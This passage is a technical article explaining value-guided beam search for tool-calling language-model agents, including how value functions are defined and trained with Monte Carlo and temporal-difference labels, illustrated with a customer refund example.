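# Value-guided beam search for tool-calling language-model agents

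## Tool-calling agents, value functions and beam search

Value-guided beam search is a method for choosing the actions of a language-model agent, a program in which a large language model solves a task by calling tools (such as a database query, a web search or a payment interface) and reading the responses. At each step, the search samples several candidate actions, scores them with a learned estimate of eventual success, and continues from only the best few. The method uses extra computation at run time to catch bad calls before later calls build on them. It does not change the language model's weights.

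### The agent loop

The model receives a history of the task and every action and tool response so far, and produces an action, usually some reasoning followed by a tool call. Software around the model executes the call and appends the response to the history, and the model acts again. An action and its response make up one step. The loop ends when the model gives a final answer or reaches a limit on steps. *The Horizon Gap* (Chen, Wang and Qu, 2026), a survey of 1,547 papers on long tasks, calls the software around the model the harness and distinguishes it from the agent itself. Value-guided search involves both, since it changes how model output turns into actions and needs a harness that can run several branches from one point.

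For example, a customer-service agent might be asked to refund order 4417 correctly and notify the customer. It has found the order and can now (A) issue the refund, (B) read the shop's refund policy, or (C) search again by customer name. The order record shows what the customer paid but not whether the shop deducts a fee, so A may refund the wrong amount. B takes an extra step but reveals the fee rule. C will most likely return the same order again.

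The language model acts as the policy, assigning a probability π(a | h) to each action a given a history h. A trajectory is a sequence of steps from the task to an end, and a partial trajectory has not ended yet. In *AgentPRM*, Xi, Liao and colleagues (2025) write the probability of a trajectory as the product of π(a | h) over its steps. This formula omits randomness in the tools' responses because they assume that the same call in the same state always has the same result. Live tools often violate this assumption.

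In the simplest setting, the only reward comes at the end, 1 for success and 0 for failure. An agent that pays the right amount on order 4417 but doesn't write to the customer gets 0, the same as an agent that pays the wrong amount, so the reward alone doesn't identify which step went wrong.

### Why errors compound

If an agent decides correctly at 80% of its steps, each step is independent of the others, and a single wrong decision ruins the run, it gets through ten steps with probability 0.8¹⁰, or about 11%. *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* (Sinha, Arun et al., 2025) gives the general form. With step accuracy p, the probability of success after t steps is pᵗ, and success falls to a rate s at a task length of roughly ln s / ln p. Success falls to 50% at about 3 steps with 80% accuracy, 7 with 90% and 69 with 99%. A better choice at each step is therefore worth extra computation, since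 raising step accuracy from 80% to 90% lifts ten-step success from 11% to 35%.

Real agents break both assumptions. Sinha and colleagues gave models a dictionary of words and numbers and asked them to keep a running sum, so the task needed neither planning nor outside knowledge. The more errors the researchers planted in earlier turns, the lower the accuracy was at turn 100, which means that earlier errors made later ones more likely. Models that reason at length before answering largely avoided this effect. Chen and colleagues therefore call independent compounding only a "useful null model". In some long-running tests, they find that runs either go well or derail completely, with little in between.

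Agents also recover from some mistakes. *ReflectPO* (2026) reports on runs by Qwen3-8B, a small open model, in which a stronger model judged each step. On τ²-bench, a benchmark of multi-turn tool use, 96% of the runs contained at least one error, and the agent later recovered from only about 19% of its erroneous steps. A larger model would probably do better, but even a modest recovery rate makes 11% too low a forecast for an agent with 80% step accuracy.

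For search, the timing of errors matters as much as their number. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (Wang, Wen et al., 2026) traced 95 failed runs of multi-agent systems back to the original error. The error typically occurred 18% of the way through the run, and the median gap before a visible symptom was another 67% of the run. In 72% of the runs, the trajectory contained evidence against the error before the failure, and in most of those no agent acted on it. A language model annotated the runs, so the percentages may not be exact. Still, the pattern favours scoring actions as the run proceeds, and it suggests that a scorer with access to the history would often have evidence of an error to use.

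Backtracking after a failure is a weaker remedy. *Choosing Before Acting* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) reports a pilot analysis of tool-use agents in which 95% of failed trajectories stayed unrecoverable after backtracking one step, and 76% after backtracking four.

### Values and advantages

A scorer needs a precise target. The state value V(h) is the expected final reward when the policy continues from history h. With a 0/1 reward and no discount for delay, it is simply the probability of success. The action value Q(h, a) is the expected final reward when the agent takes action a in history h and the policy continues afterwards. The two are linked, since V(h) is the average of Q(h, a) over the actions the policy might take, weighted by their probabilities:

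V(h) = Σ π(a | h) · Q(h, a)

The advantage of an action is Q(h, a) − V(h), the amount by which it raises or lowers the expected reward. Here are some made-up figures for order 4417:

| Action | Probability under the policy | Q | Advantage |
|---|---|---|---|
| A: issue the refund now | 0.60 | 0.50 | −0.10 |
| B: read the refund policy | 0.30 | 0.80 | +0.20 |
| C: search again by name | 0.10 | 0.60 | 0.00 |

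The state value is 0.60 × 0.50 + 0.30 × 0.80 + 0.10 × 0.60 = 0.60. Action C has zero advantage because it leaves the agent with the same choice and the same prospects, assuming the step limit is far off.

Q and the advantage rank candidates from a single history in the same order, because V is the same for all of them. They can disagree when a search compares candidates from different histories, since a mediocre action in a promising history may have a higher Q than an excellent action in a poor one. Xi and colleagues argue that a scorer for agents should capture both Q and the advantage, which they call promise and progress. Their example is a web agent that must leave a page to log in before it can post a comment there. Leaving the page looks like a move away from the goal, but the task requires it.

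All three quantities depend on the policy that continues the task. If a weaker model reads the refund policy and then pays the full amount anyway, Q for action B drops towards Q for action A, although the shop and the order are the same. A value function, meaning a learned model that estimates V or Q, therefore depends on an assumption about which policy acts next. *Test-Time Scaling in Reasoning LLMs* (Hariri, Chen et al., 2026) makes this explicit by defining the value of a partial output under a named continuation policy. The value function is usually trained on runs of the policy without search, but in deployment the policy continues with search, so the true chance of success may differ from the estimate even when the training went well.

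A search can use Q to score a call before executing it, while V can score the resulting history, including the tool's response. Waiting for the response gives the scorer more evidence but requires executing the call, so a refund would already have been issued by the time V scores it.

### Likelihood and ordinary beam search

The policy also provides a score for each action, called its log-likelihood. A language model writes an action one token (a word or a piece of one) at a time and gives each token a probability. The log-likelihood is the sum of the logarithms of those probabilities. If the probabilities in the table are for the full text of each action, the log-likelihoods are about −0.51 for A, −1.20 for B and −2.30 for C. Each additional token adds a term that is zero or negative, so long actions tend to score worse than short ones, and some implementations correct for length.

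Ordinary beam search looks for a probable sequence without trying them all. It keeps a fixed number of partial sequences, called the beam width, and extends each by every allowed next token. It then ranks all the extensions by total log-likelihood, keeps that many of the best, and repeats. A beam width of one keeps only the top-ranked extension at each step, while an unlimited width discards nothing and soon requires too much computation. At any practical width, the search may miss the most probable sequence because the opening of that sequence can rank too low to be kept.

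Even a perfect search for probable text would not solve the agent's problem. Log-likelihood measures how likely the policy is to produce an action and, as Hariri and colleagues note, does not directly measure the action's usefulness. In a typical shop's records, a refund often follows soon after someone finds the order, so a model that has learned from such records will assign action A a high probability, even for the order on which the shop charges a fee. In a pilot analysis by Li and colleagues, the tool that the model ranked higher succeeded less often than an alternative in the same context at 49% of the fork points. If each fork is a choice between two tools, the model's ranking was barely better than chance at these points. However, forks are presumably among the harder moments of a run, and the figure does not show that likelihood is worthless. Some searches add it to the value estimate.

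### One round of the search

Value-guided beam search follows the same procedure as standard beam search, but it works with whole steps instead of tokens and ranks candidates wholly or partly with a value function. There are too many possible combinations of tool calls and arguments to list, so the search samples a few candidates from the policy.

In this example, the beam width is two and the policy proposes three candidates per step. The search begins with one history, in which the agent has found order 4417. The policy proposes A, B and C, and the value function scores them 0.50, 0.80 and 0.60. The search keeps B and C and drops A, so the premature refund never reaches the payment system. An ordinary beam search with the same width would have kept A and B. The harness executes B in one copy of the environment and C in another, and appends each response to its own history. This step needs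 a restorable environment, whose state the harness can save and copy. Tools do not always allow this, and Li (2025), in *A Survey on LLM Test-Time Compute via Search*, marks actions in tool-based tasks as only "maybe" reversible.

In the next round the policy proposes three actions from each surviving history, six in all. After reading the refund policy, it might propose a refund minus the fee, a full refund, or a message to the customer. After the repeated search, it proposes A, B and C again. The search keeps the best two of the six. Both may well extend the history through B, in which case the search drops the history through C. The rounds continue until the surviving trajectories end, and the search returns the finished trajectory with the highest score.

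The value function only has to put the candidates in roughly the right order. Hariri and colleagues consider that order often more important for dropping branches than accurate probabilities. But if the search drops every partial trajectory that could have led to success, later computation cannot recover one. If the value function had scored B at 0.45, the agent would have continued with A and C and lost its most useful call for that round. Only the branch through C would have offered a second chance to read the policy.

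### Origins

Beam search comes from speech recognition. The Harpy system, which Bruce Lowerre described in a 1976 dissertation, used it to match sounds to sentences, and machine translation later relied on it heavily. Steering a search by an estimate of the final result has a separate history in games. *Tree Search for Language Model Agents* (Koh, McAleer and colleagues, 2024) traces that history through Deep Blue, the chess computer that beat Garry Kasparov in 1997, to AlphaGo, which combined tree search with neural networks to reach superhuman play at Go.

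Language models began to act as tool-using agents around 2022, with prompting methods such as ReAct that alternate reasoning and actions. Within about a year, researchers were searching over the models' partial outputs, at first mostly on puzzles and mathematics. Koh and colleagues later applied this kind of search to realistic websites. Their search always expands the most promising state found so far. Their value function is a general-purpose model that receives screenshots and a prompt, with no special training. Xi and colleagues trained a value function for agents and used it to guide a beam search over whole steps.

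A recent descendant is *KARL* (2026), a system of agents for knowledge tasks. At each step, it samples candidates and continues with the one a small value model rates highest. This is one-step lookahead, a search with beam width one. The system repeats this process several times and combines the answers.

### A map of the names

Papers on this subject use several names for similar models, and sometimes one name for different models.

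| Name | Usual meaning |
|---|---|
| Value function, value model, critic | Expected final reward from this point on |
| Outcome reward model | Whether a finished trajectory or answer succeeds |
| Process reward model | How good an intermediate step is |

"Critic" is the older term from reinforcement learning, where a critic typically learns alongside the policy it evaluates. *ToolGraph as a Q-Function for Test-Time Scaling of Tool-Use Agents* (2026) uses it this way for ArCHer, which trains a critic on a language agent's whole utterances. The two kinds of reward model come from work on mathematics. *ToolRM* (2025) traces them from answer checkers in 2021 to models that reward each solution step in 2023, and applies outcome reward models to sequences of tool calls.

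Strictly speaking, a process reward model judges whether the current step is correct, while a value model predicts whether the final solution will be correct. *The Lessons of Developing Process Reward Models in Mathematical Reasoning* (2025) points out that a common way of making labels erases this difference. Many developers label a step by continuing from it several times and checking the final answers. A model trained on these labels learns to predict future success, so it is a value model even if it is called a process reward model. The strict definition is also hard to apply to agents, since a click on the wrong button may be harmless if the next click goes back. The model in *AgentPRM* is called a process reward model but estimates Q, with an added term for the advantage.

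The distinction between outcome reward models and value functions is also blurry. According to the textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025), an outcome reward model often makes a prediction at every token, with the final result as each token's label. On an unfinished trajectory, such a model estimates something very close to V. Notation can also be misleading. Li and colleagues write V(s, a) for the probability of success after a particular tool call, which is usually written as Q, and their definition does not specify which policy continues the task. It is therefore safer to classify a model by its training label than by its name. A model trained to predict the final reward from partial trajectories is a value function, and its estimates are for the policy that produced those trajectories.

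## Collecting trajectories and labelling them with outcomes

To train a value function, a developer needs many partial trajectories, each labelled with a number for how well it is likely to turn out. Few tasks come with such labels, so most developers run an agent on many tasks, check how each run ends, and use that result to label the steps before it. These are called Monte Carlo labels.

### Running the policy

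Values depend on which policy acts next, so the natural source of data is the policy that the search will later guide. *KARL* trains its value model on runs of the finished policy. In *Guided Search Strategies in Non-Serializable Environments with Applications to Software Engineering Agents*, Zainullina, Golubev and colleagues (2025) built the policy and the data together. They gathered 6,500 issues (reported bugs and requests, each with the code change that resolved it) from 2,500 Python repositories. In each round, the current policy attempted every issue, and each run received a reward of 1 if it solved the issue and 0 otherwise. They then fine-tuned the policy on selected successful runs and started the next round. This produced 80,000 trajectories, or about 12 per issue.

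The policy in that project learned only from successful runs, but the value function also learned from failures. A value function must be trained on both, because if a developer keeps only successful runs, every label is 1, and a function that outputs 1 for any input fits the data perfectly.

Runs that never reach an answer are harder to handle. An agent that searches for order 4417 by customer name until it hits the step limit has failed, and a search should learn to avoid that pattern. *Seer* (Zhou, Zhou and colleagues, 2026), a system that guides small research agents, leaves out runs that end in an error or a timeout without an answer. This keeps network faults out of the data, but it can also remove runs in which the agent made no progress before time ran out.

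### How many attempts, and on which tasks

When some attempts at a task succeed and others fail, the value function can learn how different choices turn out in nearly the same situation. Several attempts at that task are then more useful than the same number spread over many tasks. If the policy solves a task with probability p, n independent attempts include both a success and a failure with probability 1 − pⁿ − (1 − p)ⁿ. For a task that the policy solves 10% of the time, this probability is 34% with four attempts, 57% with eight and 81% with sixteen.

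To collect training data for its policy, *KARL* makes eight attempts at each question and drops the questions that the agent always or never solves. On a question it always solves, every choice leads to the same result. A question it never solves may be too hard, or its reference answer may be wrong. Another language model then filters out ambiguous questions and incorrect reference answers from the rest.

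The same reasoning applies to a value function that will rank actions, since a task whose runs all have the same outcome gives no reason to prefer one action to another. Such tasks do carry information about difficulty. The value function of Zainullina and colleagues scored runs that later succeeded slightly higher from the first step, so it had learned something about difficulty from the issue description. A search compares candidates within one task and does not need this information. But a developer who wants to read the output as a probability of success should keep these tasks in their natural proportion, because dropping them changes the success rate in the data.

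Training and validation data should not share tasks. Eight runs on order 4417 start the same way and reveal the same fee, so a value function trained on six of them can score the other two using what it memorized. Its validation accuracy would be high but would be a poor predictor of its accuracy on new orders. Zhou and colleagues therefore keep all trajectories for a question on the same side of the split. *KARL* also removes generated training questions that closely paraphrase held-out questions.

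### V or Q as the target

A developer can cut a trajectory in two places to make a training example. Cutting just after a tool response gives an example for V. Cutting after the action but before the response gives an example for Q. The final outcome can serve as the label in both cases. The two values differ by an average over the responses o that the tool might return:

Q(h, a) = Σ P(o | h, a) · V(h, a, o)

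Suppose the refund policy page loads 90% of the time, and the agent then succeeds with probability 0.85. Otherwise the call returns an error, and the agent succeeds with probability 0.35. Then Q for reading the policy is 0.9 × 0.85 + 0.1 × 0.35 = 0.80, the figure in the earlier table. A value function for V can assign different values to the two cases, but only after the call.

The choice between V and Q determines how many calls the search must execute. With a beam width of two and three candidates per step, a search that ranks by V executes six calls in six copies of the environment and discards four of the results, while one that ranks by Q executes only the two calls it keeps. A harness that cannot copy the environment can still use Q to choose one call to execute. Zainullina and colleagues chose Q because their agent works in Docker containers, isolated software environments whose running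 processes are hard to save and restore reliably. They add a special token at the end of each agent turn and train the model to output the action value there.

*KARL* trains its value model with a label on every token the policy wrote, but not on tool-response tokens. The model's output at the last token of a search query therefore estimates Q, so the harness can choose between two queries before running either.

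Zhou and colleagues train one model to estimate V and another to predict tool responses, so that the value model can score a call without executing it. They tested the value model on GAIA, a benchmark of questions that require tools, with four candidate calls per step. An agent built on the 9-billion-parameter Qwen3.5 model answered 45.6% of the questions correctly when the value model was given real responses to all four calls, 35.9% when it was given predicted responses, and 31.1% when it was given only the calls. Real responses gave better results than calls alone for six of the eight agents tested. This shows that responses contain useful evidence, but it is not a fair test of Q as a target, because the value model was trained on histories that included responses. A model trained on calls alone would probably score them better.

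### Copying the final outcome to every step

The simplest Monte Carlo label gives every step of a trajectory the final reward r, so that yₜ = r for every t. *KARL* uses this label to train a small language model with 4 billion parameters. For one trajectory, the loss is

L = −Σ zₜ [ r ln pₜ + (1 − r) ln(1 − pₜ) ]

where pₜ is the predicted probability of success after token t, and zₜ is 1 for tokens the policy wrote and 0 for all others. This is the cross-entropy loss, the standard loss for yes-or-no predictions. It is small when the model gives a high probability to successful runs and a low one to failures.

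Many individual labels are misleading. When a run fails only because the agent forgot to write to the customer, even the sensible decision to read the refund policy gets 0. These errors average out over many runs. If 100 runs pass through the same history and 80 of them succeed, the loss at that history is lowest when p = 0.80, which estimates the true value V or Q. In practice, two long histories are almost never identical, so the model has to generalise from similar ones, and a rare situation may have only a few noisy labels. Temporal-difference labels, the subject of the next section, reduce this noise.

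The main advantage of copying is that it takes little compute. Each run starts at the beginning and goes forward once, so the method works even where the harness cannot restore an earlier state.

### Discounting by the steps remaining

Zhou and colleagues also use the final outcome but shrink it according to the number of steps left:

Gₜ = γ^(T − t) · R

Here R is 1 for a correct final answer and 0 for a wrong one, T is the last step, and γ is a discount factor, set to 0.95. Every step of a failed run is labelled 0. In a successful run, the label is 1 at the end, 0.77 five steps earlier, 0.60 ten steps earlier and 0.36 twenty steps earlier. Unlike the copied outcome, this label can distinguish between two successful runs of the same task, since the shorter one gets higher labels at the start.

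The value function is a 9-billion-parameter language model with a new output layer that treats the estimate as a classification problem. The layer divides the range from −1 to 1 into 201 equal bins and assigns each bin a probability. During training, a narrow bell curve spreads each label over the nearest bins, so that a label of 0.60 also gives some credit to predictions of 0.59 and 0.61. The loss is the cross-entropy between this spread-out label and the predicted probabilities:

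L = −Σ y_b ln p_b

where y_b is the share of the label in bin b and p_b is the predicted probability of that bin. To get a single score, the model multiplies the centre of each bin by its probability and adds up the results. The training set has about a million samples. A single pass over a trajectory scores all its labelled histories, and the prediction at each one depends only on the text before it.

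The discount means that the resulting score is not a probability of success. At γ = 0.95, a history that is certain to succeed in twenty steps has a target of 0.36. One with an even chance of success in five steps has an average target of 0.5 × 0.77, or about 0.39, and ranks higher. This preference may be reasonable when it is important to use few steps, but it can make the search favour short attempts over more reliable ones. For order 4417, the discount lowers the score for reading the refund policy because reading it adds a step. Each extra step lowers the value by only 5%, a much smaller change than the gain from 0.50 to 0.80 in the example, but these reductions add up on a long task.

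There is also reason for caution because the trajectories come from several agents, so the score reflects a mixture of policies. The data are also missing unanswered runs, which would have lowered the average.

### Restarting several runs from each step

A developer with a restorable environment can measure the value of a step directly, by running the policy several times from that point. If k of K runs succeed, there are two common labels:

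averaged label = k / K

any-success label = 1 if k ≥ 1, otherwise 0

Averaged labels and any-success labels both come from work on mathematics. *Math-Shepherd* (2023), which trained models to score solution steps without human labels, calls the first "soft" estimation and the second "hard" estimation. If 2 runs in 16 succeed, the soft label is 0.125 and the hard label is 1.

The averaged label is an unbiased estimate of the value, whereas the any-success label estimates the chance that at least one of K runs succeeds, which is 1 − (1 − Q)^K. With 16 runs, an action with a Q of 0.125 gets the label 1 about 88% of the time. The three actions for order 4417, with Q values of 0.50, 0.80 and 0.60, all get it more than 99.99% of the time. A value function trained on these labels would score all three almost equally, so it would give a search little basis for choosing between them.

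The any-success label is popular because developers working on mathematical reasoning have a different question, which is whether a step is logically correct. They can argue that one correct continuation shows that the step did not rule out a correct answer. *Improve Mathematical Reasoning in Language Models by Automated Process Supervision* (2024) takes this view. *The Lessons of Developing Process Reward Models in Mathematical Reasoning* supports it with an experiment in which any-success labels clearly outperformed averaged labels after data filtering. Averaging gives many correct steps a label below 1, which makes them harder to distinguish from incorrect ones. The averages were also noisy because each came from only eight runs. At a true value of 0.5, the standard error is then about 0.18, which is more than the gap between actions A and C.

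The rule can mislabel steps even when the goal is only to judge correctness. *An Efficient and Precise Training Data Construction Framework for Process-supervised Reward Model* (2025) points out that the model completing the solution may repair a flawed step, which then gets the label 1. A value function should count such repairs, because the history after a mistake has a high value if the policy often recovers from it. The averaged label credits recovery in proportion to how often it happens.

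The two labels also tend to go with different losses. *SCOPE* (2025), a method for labelling mathematical solutions with less computation, uses cross-entropy for any-success labels and squared error for averages. Cross-entropy also works for averages because, like squared error, it is lowest when the prediction equals the expected label.

Restarting sixteen times from each step of a ten-step trajectory takes 160 runs. *Improve Mathematical Reasoning in Language Models by Automated Process Supervision* avoids most of these runs by using binary search. The search restarts from the middle of a solution, looks for the first error in the second half if any run succeeds and in the first half if none does, and repeats. This finds a single fatal error quickly but leaves most steps without a value. It also fits agents poorly because they may go wrong and recover several times.

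The larger obstacle is that many tool calls cannot be undone. *Neglected Free Lunch from Post-training* (2026) gives the examples of sending an email and deleting a file, after which a developer cannot simply restart from the earlier state. A simulated shop with a resettable database would avoid this problem for order 4417, but a real payment system would not. Tools that only read data are much easier to handle. Zhou and colleagues branch from the middle of trajectories using real searches and page visits, because the history is nearly all the state their agents have.

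### Labels from tree search

Two projects from 2024 and early 2025 used a search tree to decide where to make the extra runs. In *Enhancing Decision-Making for LLM Agents via Step-Level Q-Value Models*, Zhai, Yang and colleagues (2024) used Monte Carlo tree search, which repeatedly extends promising branches, runs the policy to the end, and averages the results back up the tree. For each task they ran up to 30 iterations, sampled five actions at each expansion, and stopped early if a run earned the full reward. They estimated each action's Q-value as the average reward of the runs that passed through it.

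These estimates are rough because they come from so few runs, so the researchers used them only to build pairs of actions. They paired each action on the best trajectory in the tree with the lowest-valued alternative from the same history. They then trained a 1.3-billion-parameter model on these pairs with direct preference optimisation, which raises the probability of the better action in a pair relative to the worse one. To score an action, they subtracted its log-probability under the original model from its log-probability under the trained model and multiplied the result by a constant.

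The agent sampled five candidates per step and executed the one with the highest score. On WebShop, a simulated online shop with rewards from 0 to 1, this raised the average reward of a small agent built on Phi-3-mini from 0.30 to 0.61. On HotPotQA, where the agent answers questions by searching Wikipedia, the average rose from 0.20 to 0.35. Pairs of single actions worked better than pairs of whole trajectories, which reached 0.50 on WebShop. On new tasks, the model put the better action first in 83% of WebShop pairs but 67% of HotPotQA pairs. The researchers attribute the lower HotPotQA figure to the yes-or-no reward and the early stopping, which left less information for telling actions apart.

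This design suits one-step lookahead better than a wider beam. Each training pair compares two actions from the same history, so the loss does not make scores from different histories comparable. A search with a beam width of two has to compare scores across histories.

Lin, Tang and colleagues (2025), in *QLASS*, trained on numerical labels. Their agent was a Llama-2 model with 7 billion parameters, first fine-tuned on expert trajectories. It built an exploration tree for each task, branching only in the early steps and no longer expanding a branch once it had led to a reward of zero. The label for each action takes the best of its children instead of their average:

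Q(h, a) = r + γ · max Q(h′, a′)

Here h′ is the next history, a′ ranges over the actions explored there, r is the immediate reward (usually zero before the end), and γ is 0.9. The researchers rescaled the labels in each tree to run from 0 to 1 and trained the value function with squared error.

Using the maximum means assuming that the agent will make the best explored choice at every later step. With a 0/1 reward, the label before rescaling is γ raised to the number of steps to the nearest success, or 0 if the tree contains none. This is the any-success label with a discount, so 2 successes in 16 get the same label as 16 in 16 if the shortest path to a success is equally long. Rescaling also makes labels from different tasks hard to compare, because the best action in every tree gets 1 regardless of the task's difficulty.

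The method nevertheless worked well. On unseen tasks in ALFWorld, a text simulation of household chores, the score rose from 67.2 for the fine-tuned agent to 82.8. On WebShop it rose from 63.1 to 70.3. Part of the gain comes from selection, because the published algorithm runs several guided trajectories and keeps the one with the best true reward. That reward is not available in deployment. A best-of-N baseline that also selected by true reward, with a similar budget, scored 69.4 on ALFWorld and 67.9 on WebShop.

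Lin and colleagues also compared three labels from the same trees. The maximum gave the best results, followed by the average and then the copied outcome, with only a small gap between the last two. This is evidence against always preferring averages, but the comparison measured how well each label helped select new training data for the agent, not how well it guided search at run time. The trees also stopped growing where runs had failed, so their averages were biased estimates of the policy's success rate.

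### When the policy changes

A value function that is accurate for the policy that generated its training data can be wrong for the policy it guides. Suppose an agent can work out a refund by reading the shop's written rules or by calling a fee calculator. A strong model succeeds 90% of the time with the rules and 70% with the calculator, while a weak model succeeds 30% and 60% of the time. A value function trained on equal amounts of data from both models, with no input identifying which model is acting, learns 0.60 for the rules and 0.65 for the calculator. It therefore steers the strong model towards the calculator, which is the worse option for that model.

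Restarted runs have the same weakness. *Athena* (2025), which scores steps in problems with images and text, observes that a strong model can reach the right answer from a wrong step and a weak one may fail from a correct step. Labels also go out of date when the policy is trained further. *KARL* compares 16 attempts per question before and after a round of reinforcement learning. Of the questions the agent had solved only sometimes before training, it solved 33.3% on every attempt afterwards. Of those it had never solved, it solved 37.2% on some attempts.

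A value function trained on one agent's trajectories can still help other agents. Zhai and colleagues trained theirs on data from Phi-3-mini and used it to guide three others on WebShop. Llama-3.1-8B rose from 0.48 to 0.60, GPT-4o-mini from 0.49 to 0.64, and GPT-4-turbo from 0.58 to 0.64. These gains were smaller than Phi-3-mini's, which the researchers attribute to actions and histories unlike those in the training data. However, all four agents ended between 0.60 and 0.64, so the stronger ones may have had less room to improve. On HotPotQA, GPT-4o-mini reached 0.46 with a value function trained on its own data and 0.44 with one trained on Phi-3-mini's, a difference of about two answers on the 100 test questions.

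One remedy is to name the policy in the value function's prompt. Zainullina and colleagues had data from a series of policies, so they added an identifier for the policy that produced each trajectory. The value function can then learn a separate estimate for each policy, and at run time the developer supplies the identifier of the policy in use. In the refund example, this would let the value function score the text higher for the strong model and the calculator higher for the weak one.

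An identifier only helps if the training data include that policy. The researchers also guided an agent based on GPT-4o, which had produced none of the training trajectories, using the new identifier "gpt-4o". One-step lookahead still raised its success rate from 22.0% to 27.2% on 50 software problems. But the value function's scores stopped rising in the middle of successful GPT-4o runs, which suggests that it failed to recognise good intermediate steps. The researchers report no comparison without identifiers, so it is unclear how much they contributed even for policies in the training data. A developer who can run the new policy should collect some of its trajectories.

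Search also changes the policy, because it picks the highest-scoring candidates, including actions that the value function overrates. In the same project, one-step lookahead raised the average scores of runs that went on to fail. Zainullina and colleagues suggest collecting these guided runs, labelling them with their true outcomes and retraining the value function over several rounds.

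## Training the value function by temporal differences

A Monte Carlo label scores every step in a run by how that run ended. Temporal-difference (TD) labels also draw on other runs, because the target for a step is the value function's estimate one step later. If most runs on order 4417 succeed once the agent knows the fee, the estimate after it reads the refund policy is high, so that step gets a high label even in a run that fails. Richard Sutton set out the method in 1988. Its weakness is that the labels come from a function that is still being trained and may be wrong.

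### From the definition of V to a target

The state value is the expected final reward from a history. Between one history and the next, the policy picks an action and the tool returns a response. Averaging over both links the values of neighbouring histories:

V(hₜ) = Σ π(a | hₜ) Σ P(o | hₜ, a) · V(hₜ, a, o)

In words, the value now is the average of the values one step later. If a step can also earn an immediate reward rₜ, and γ discounts the future, the equation becomes

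V(hₜ) = E[ rₜ + γ · V(hₜ₊₁) ]

The true values satisfy this equation exactly. A value function in training usually does not, and the mismatch shows which way to correct it. Write v(h) for its current estimate. Once a run has moved from hₜ to hₜ₊₁, the one-step target and the TD error are

yₜ = rₜ + γ · v(hₜ₊₁)

δₜ = yₜ − v(hₜ)

No history follows the last step, so its target is the final reward. Every other target contains an estimate. In the 0/1 setting, the real outcome therefore directly affects only the last step's target, and its influence spreads back to earlier steps as training continues.

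A value function for Q uses the same formula, but with q evaluated at the next action the agent took: yₜ = rₜ + γ · q(hₜ₊₁, aₜ₊₁). This estimates Q for the policy that produced the run. Replacing that action with the best available one gives the value of a more selective agent, as in the tree labels of the previous section.

### The lambda-return

A developer does not have to choose between the next estimate and the final outcome. The λ-return blends them, with a number λ between 0 and 1:

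Gₜ = rₜ + γ · [ (1 − λ) · v(hₜ₊₁) + λ · Gₜ₊₁ ]

G is computed backwards from the last step, where it equals the final reward. With λ = 0 it is the one-step target, and with λ = 1 it is the Monte Carlo label, which does not depend on the value estimates.

Most code reaches the same number through generalized advantage estimation (GAE), which John Schulman and colleagues published in 2015. GAE adds up the TD errors from step t onwards and shrinks each by a further factor of γλ:

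Aₜ = δₜ + γλ · Aₜ₊₁

Subtracting v(hₜ) from both sides of the formula for Gₜ gives this recursion, so Gₜ = v(hₜ) + Aₜ. One backward pass therefore yields both the advantage estimate Aₜ, which reinforcement learning uses to update a policy, and the value function's target Gₜ.

Suppose a run on order 4417 succeeds in four steps. The agent finds the order, opens the refund policy and gets an error page, tries again and reads the fee, then refunds the right amount with a message to the customer. Rewards are not discounted, and the final reward is 1.

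| Step | Estimate before the step | TD error | One-step target | Target with λ = 0.7 | Monte Carlo target |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1: find the order | 0.5 | +0.1 | 0.6 | 0.70 | 1 |
| 2: open the policy, get an error | 0.6 | −0.3 | 0.3 | 0.75 | 1 |
| 3: try again, read the fee | 0.3 | +0.5 | 0.8 | 0.94 | 1 |
| 4: pay and notify | 0.8 | +0.2 | 1 | 1 | 1 |

For step 3, the λ-return is 0.3 × 0.8 + 0.7 × 1 = 0.94. For step 2 it is 0.3 × 0.3 + 0.7 × 0.94, or about 0.75, and for step 1 it is 0.3 × 0.6 + 0.7 × 0.75, or about 0.70.

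The dip to 0.3 affects the three kinds of target very differently. The one-step target for step 2 is the dip itself, so training halves the estimate for that step's history, even though this run went on to succeed. The Monte Carlo target does not depend on the dip. In the λ-return, the dip has a weight of 0.3 in the target for step 2 and 0.21 in the target for step 1. If the estimate had been 0.8 instead of 0.3, the λ-return targets for steps 2 and 1 would have been about 0.15 and 0.11 higher.

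Whether the dip should count depends on its cause. If the policy page often fails, and failures often lead to wrong refunds, the low target belongs in the average and corrects an optimistic estimate. If the value function scores the error page too low because its training data had no such page, the one-step target copies the mistake to the step before. Step 3 has a target of 0.8, so training eventually corrects the mistake, but the correction takes one round to reach step 3 and another to reach step 2.

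### Bias and variance

The argument for TD labels is that they vary less than Monte Carlo labels. In the running example, reading the refund policy has a Q of 0.80. Its Monte Carlo label is 1 in 80% of runs and 0 in the rest, so the standard deviation is 0.40. Suppose the page loads in 90% of runs, and the value function already has accurate estimates for what follows, 0.85 if the page loads and 0.35 if it does not. The one-step TD target then has the same average but a standard deviation of 0.15. With these targets, about 14 runs estimate the average as precisely as 100 runs with Monte Carlo labels.

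The disadvantage of one-step targets is bias. If the value function estimates the value of the loaded page at only 0.65, the average one-step target for reading it falls from 0.80 to 0.62, barely above the 0.60 for searching again by name. More runs up to that point don't help, because the estimate after the page has to improve first, and only runs that continue from there can improve it.

A value of λ between 0 and 1 trades one problem for the other. Its effect depends on how much of the run is left, so the same λ can produce nearly Monte Carlo labels on a short task and nearly pure TD labels on a long one. With λ = 0.7, the final reward has a weight of 0.34 if there are three later estimates between a step and the end. If there are ten, the weight is 0.03 and the target consists almost entirely of other estimates. With λ = 0.95, the weights are 0.86 and 0.60.

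### AgentPRM's labels and losses

*AgentPRM* is the most detailed published example of using TD labels to guide an agent's search. Xi and colleagues sample 16 complete trajectories for each training task, without restarting from intermediate steps, and process them in batches. For each batch, the current value function scores every action, and GAE with λ = 0.95 turns the scores and the final reward into targets. A gradient step then moves the value function towards those targets. They use the updated function to compute the next batch's targets. Training lasts at most five passes over the data.

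Anyone implementing the published formulas should check the indices, because the formulas define the error at step t from the scores at steps t − 1 and t. Without a discount, the target for every step except the last therefore includes that step's own current score, with a weight of 1 − λ. At λ = 0.95, this 5% share has little effect beyond slowing training slightly. At λ = 0, the target would equal the current score, and only the last step's score would be trained. The last error also has to use the final reward in place of the last score, since using both would count the outcome twice.

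The value function has two losses. Write qₜ for its score at step t and yₜ for the target:

value loss = ½ (qₜ − yₜ)²

change loss = [ (qₜ − qₜ₋₁) − (yₜ − yₜ₋₁) ]²

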